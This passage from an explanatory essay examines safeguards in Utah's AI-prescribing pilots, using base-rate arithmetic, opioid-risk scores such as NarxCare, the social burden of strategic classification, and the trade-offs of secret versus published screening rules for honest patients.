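Accounts of the human review differ slightly. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), a doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. In the next stage, covering 500 patients, doctors check prescriptions daily after the AI issues them, and later they check a weekly sample. According to the state, two doctors must approve each prescription in the first stage. The pilot can advance only if doctors agree with the AI at least 95% of the time and the AI has never missed one of its mandatory stops.

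The pilot seems to have no published results yet. Nolla says clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the AI's recommendations in earlier real cases, but this figure has the same limitation as Doctronic's. Utah is bringing in outside evaluators to test the safeguards of its medical pilots. The evaluators could learn more about gaming by trying to get a cream for someone who doesn't qualify than by measuring agreement with clinicians again.

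### When most people flagged are honest

Utah's protections mostly apply to everyone. A service could instead intrude on fewer patients by using a detector to pick out suspicious requests, but when most patients are honest, even a good detector can flag more honest people than liars.

Suppose a service receives 10,000 requests, 200 of them dishonest. Its detector flags 90% of the dishonest requests and 5% of the honest ones.

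| | Dishonest | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 180 | 490 | 670 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 9,310 | 9,330 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Of the 670 people flagged, 490 (73%) are honest. If the service refuses everyone flagged, it turns away 2.7 honest patients for each liar it stops. For half of its flags to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 1.8% or, with the same detector, just over 5% of requests would have to be dishonest.

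The detector is more useful if a flag leads to a check instead of a refusal. Suppose the service asks flagged patients to be weighed at a pharmacy, the weigh-in exposes every liar, and one honest patient in ten gives up because of the trouble. The service would then stop 180 liars and lose 49 honest patients. Weighing everyone would stop the other 20 liars but lose another 931 honest patients. Losing that many might be justified for a dangerous drug, but hardly for an acne cream.

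False alarms also add up over time. If each request had an independent 5% chance of a false flag, an honest patient who made one request a month would have a 46% chance of being falsely flagged at least once in a year. In practice the errors aren't independent. Someone with an unusual body, illness or way of writing may trigger the detector every time, while most patients never do.

### Opioid-risk scores

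Bamboo Health's NarxCare, which American doctors already use, shows what happens to honest patients when they look suspicious. It uses state records of controlled drugs to give patients scores from 0 to 999. The scores rise with factors such as the number of prescribers and pharmacies a patient has used and the amount of drugs she has received. This evidence is hard to fake because pharmacies report it directly. The company tells doctors not to refuse a drug because of a score alone.

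Szalavitz (2021), in Wired's *The Pain Was Unbearable. So Why Did Doctors Turn Her Away?*, describes a Michigan woman, called Kathryn in the article, who had endometriosis and went to hospital in severe pain. Staff stopped giving her opioids and discharged her. Her gynaecologist then dropped her as a patient, citing her NarxCare report. Kathryn worked out that a likely cause was the controlled drugs that vets had prescribed for her dogs, which were recorded under her name.

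The conclusion drawn from such a record can be wrong even when every entry is true. A patient with several illnesses may also see many prescribers because she needs several specialists. In *Dosing Discrimination*, the legal scholar Oliva (2022) argues that the measures behind these scores probably inflate them for women, racial minorities, rural and uninsured people, and patients with disabilities. Oliva analyzes how the scores work but doesn't count wrong decisions, so neither this analysis nor Kathryn's case can show how often such mistakes happen.

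A patient who is refused treatment can have trouble finding another doctor. For *Access to Primary Care Clinics for Patients With Chronic Pain Receiving Opioids* (Lagisetty, Healy and colleagues, 2019), researchers phoned 194 clinics in Michigan, posing as new patients who took opioids for long-term pain. About 41% of the clinics said their clinicians would not prescribe the drugs. The callers had no NarxCare scores, so the scores didn't cause these refusals, but a real patient who had lost her doctor because of a score would have had to look for a new one among the same clinics.

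Losing treatment can also be dangerous. Agnoli, Xing and colleagues (2021) studied American patients on stable, long-term, high doses of opioids. After doctors began reducing the dose, patients had 9.3 overdoses per 100 person-years, compared with 5.5 in periods without a reduction. Doctors may have reduced doses for patients who were already at greater risk, so the reduction may not explain the whole difference. The result is still a reason not to assume that refusal is the safe choice when a detector raises doubts.

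### The burden on people who qualify

A protection can harm honest patients even if it never makes a wrong decision about them. Milli, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, measured this by the social burden, the effort that qualified people must make to be accepted:

B(f) = E[ min over x′ with f(x′) = 1 of c(x, x′), given that the person is qualified ]

As before, x is the person's true features, and c(x, x′) is the cost of presenting x′ instead. The formula averages the lowest cost at which each qualified person can satisfy the rule f. That cost is 0 for anyone whose true features already satisfy the rule.

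Suppose patients who are eligible for the weight-loss drug are spread evenly between a body mass index of 30 and 40, and each point takes 25 units to fake. With a threshold of 30, the burden is 0. If the service raises the threshold to 34 to keep out liars, 40% of eligible patients fall below it. They are two points short on average, and faking two points takes 50 units, so the average burden across all eligible patients is 20 units.

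Milli and colleagues proved that, in their model, an institution also increases this burden when it becomes stricter to protect its accuracy against gaming. The increase may fall unequally. If changing their features is twice as hard for one group of patients, that group's burden in the example rises to 40. In a simulation with American credit scores, the researchers found that stricter thresholds widened the gap between white and Black borrowers.

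Verification can exclude honest patients even when its average burden looks acceptable. Suppose a drug is worth 30 units to each eligible patient, and a weigh-in imposes a burden of 5 units on the 80% who live near a pharmacy and 40 on the 20% who live far away. The average burden is only 12 units, but the rule would exclude a fifth of the people it was meant to serve, because for those who live far away the trip is a greater burden than the drug is worth. Utah's office had a similar concern when it declined to require health records, since rural patients and those without a regular doctor were among the people it most wanted to reach.

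A service can reduce the burden on honest patients by offering several ways to prove the same fact. An applicant could visit a pharmacy, have a video call, or let the service see a recent weight in her GP's record. Each option has to be reasonably hard to fake, because people who want to lie will choose the easiest one.

### Secret rules and published ones

Kathryn's experience also shows why people object to secret rules. The exact formula behind her scores was proprietary, so she had to guess what had gone wrong before contesting it. If a service explains its rule, honest patients can correct its mistakes, but others can learn what to say. In the Kenyan experiment, publishing the formula made ordinary prediction rules 23% less accurate. Secrecy isn't a full solution, because applicants still learn from each other's results, and people with few connections learn least.

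A published rule helps a liar most when it relies on the patient's word. Utah publishes the full list of drugs in each pilot. Knowing that controlled substances are excluded doesn't help a patient get one, and a patient who knows that she needs a blood test still has to take it. But some of Utah's published rules do rely on what patients say. Legion's AI must refer patients to a clinician if they report suicidal thoughts or signs of mania, so a patient who wants a quick refill, or fears being sent to hospital, knows what to leave out. Keeping that rule secret would help only until she had been referred once. A clinician who knows her may notice the problem even if she doesn't mention it.

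A service can also explain a refusal without revealing how it detects lies. If its software flags an applicant's photograph as possibly edited, telling her which part looked wrong would help a dishonest applicant produce a better fake. The service could instead tell her that it couldn't confirm her weight and that a pharmacy will weigh her for free. This tells an honest patient what is in dispute and how to settle it. The only thing a dishonest patient would learn is that she has to be weighed in person.

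This works for weight because a scale can verify the patient's claim. No similar test exists for back pain or low mood, so a refused patient needs someone who will listen to her and has the authority to overrule the system. That person may sometimes believe a liar. But without an appeal, the 490 honest people in the earlier example could not show that the detector was wrong, and the service would probably never find out.
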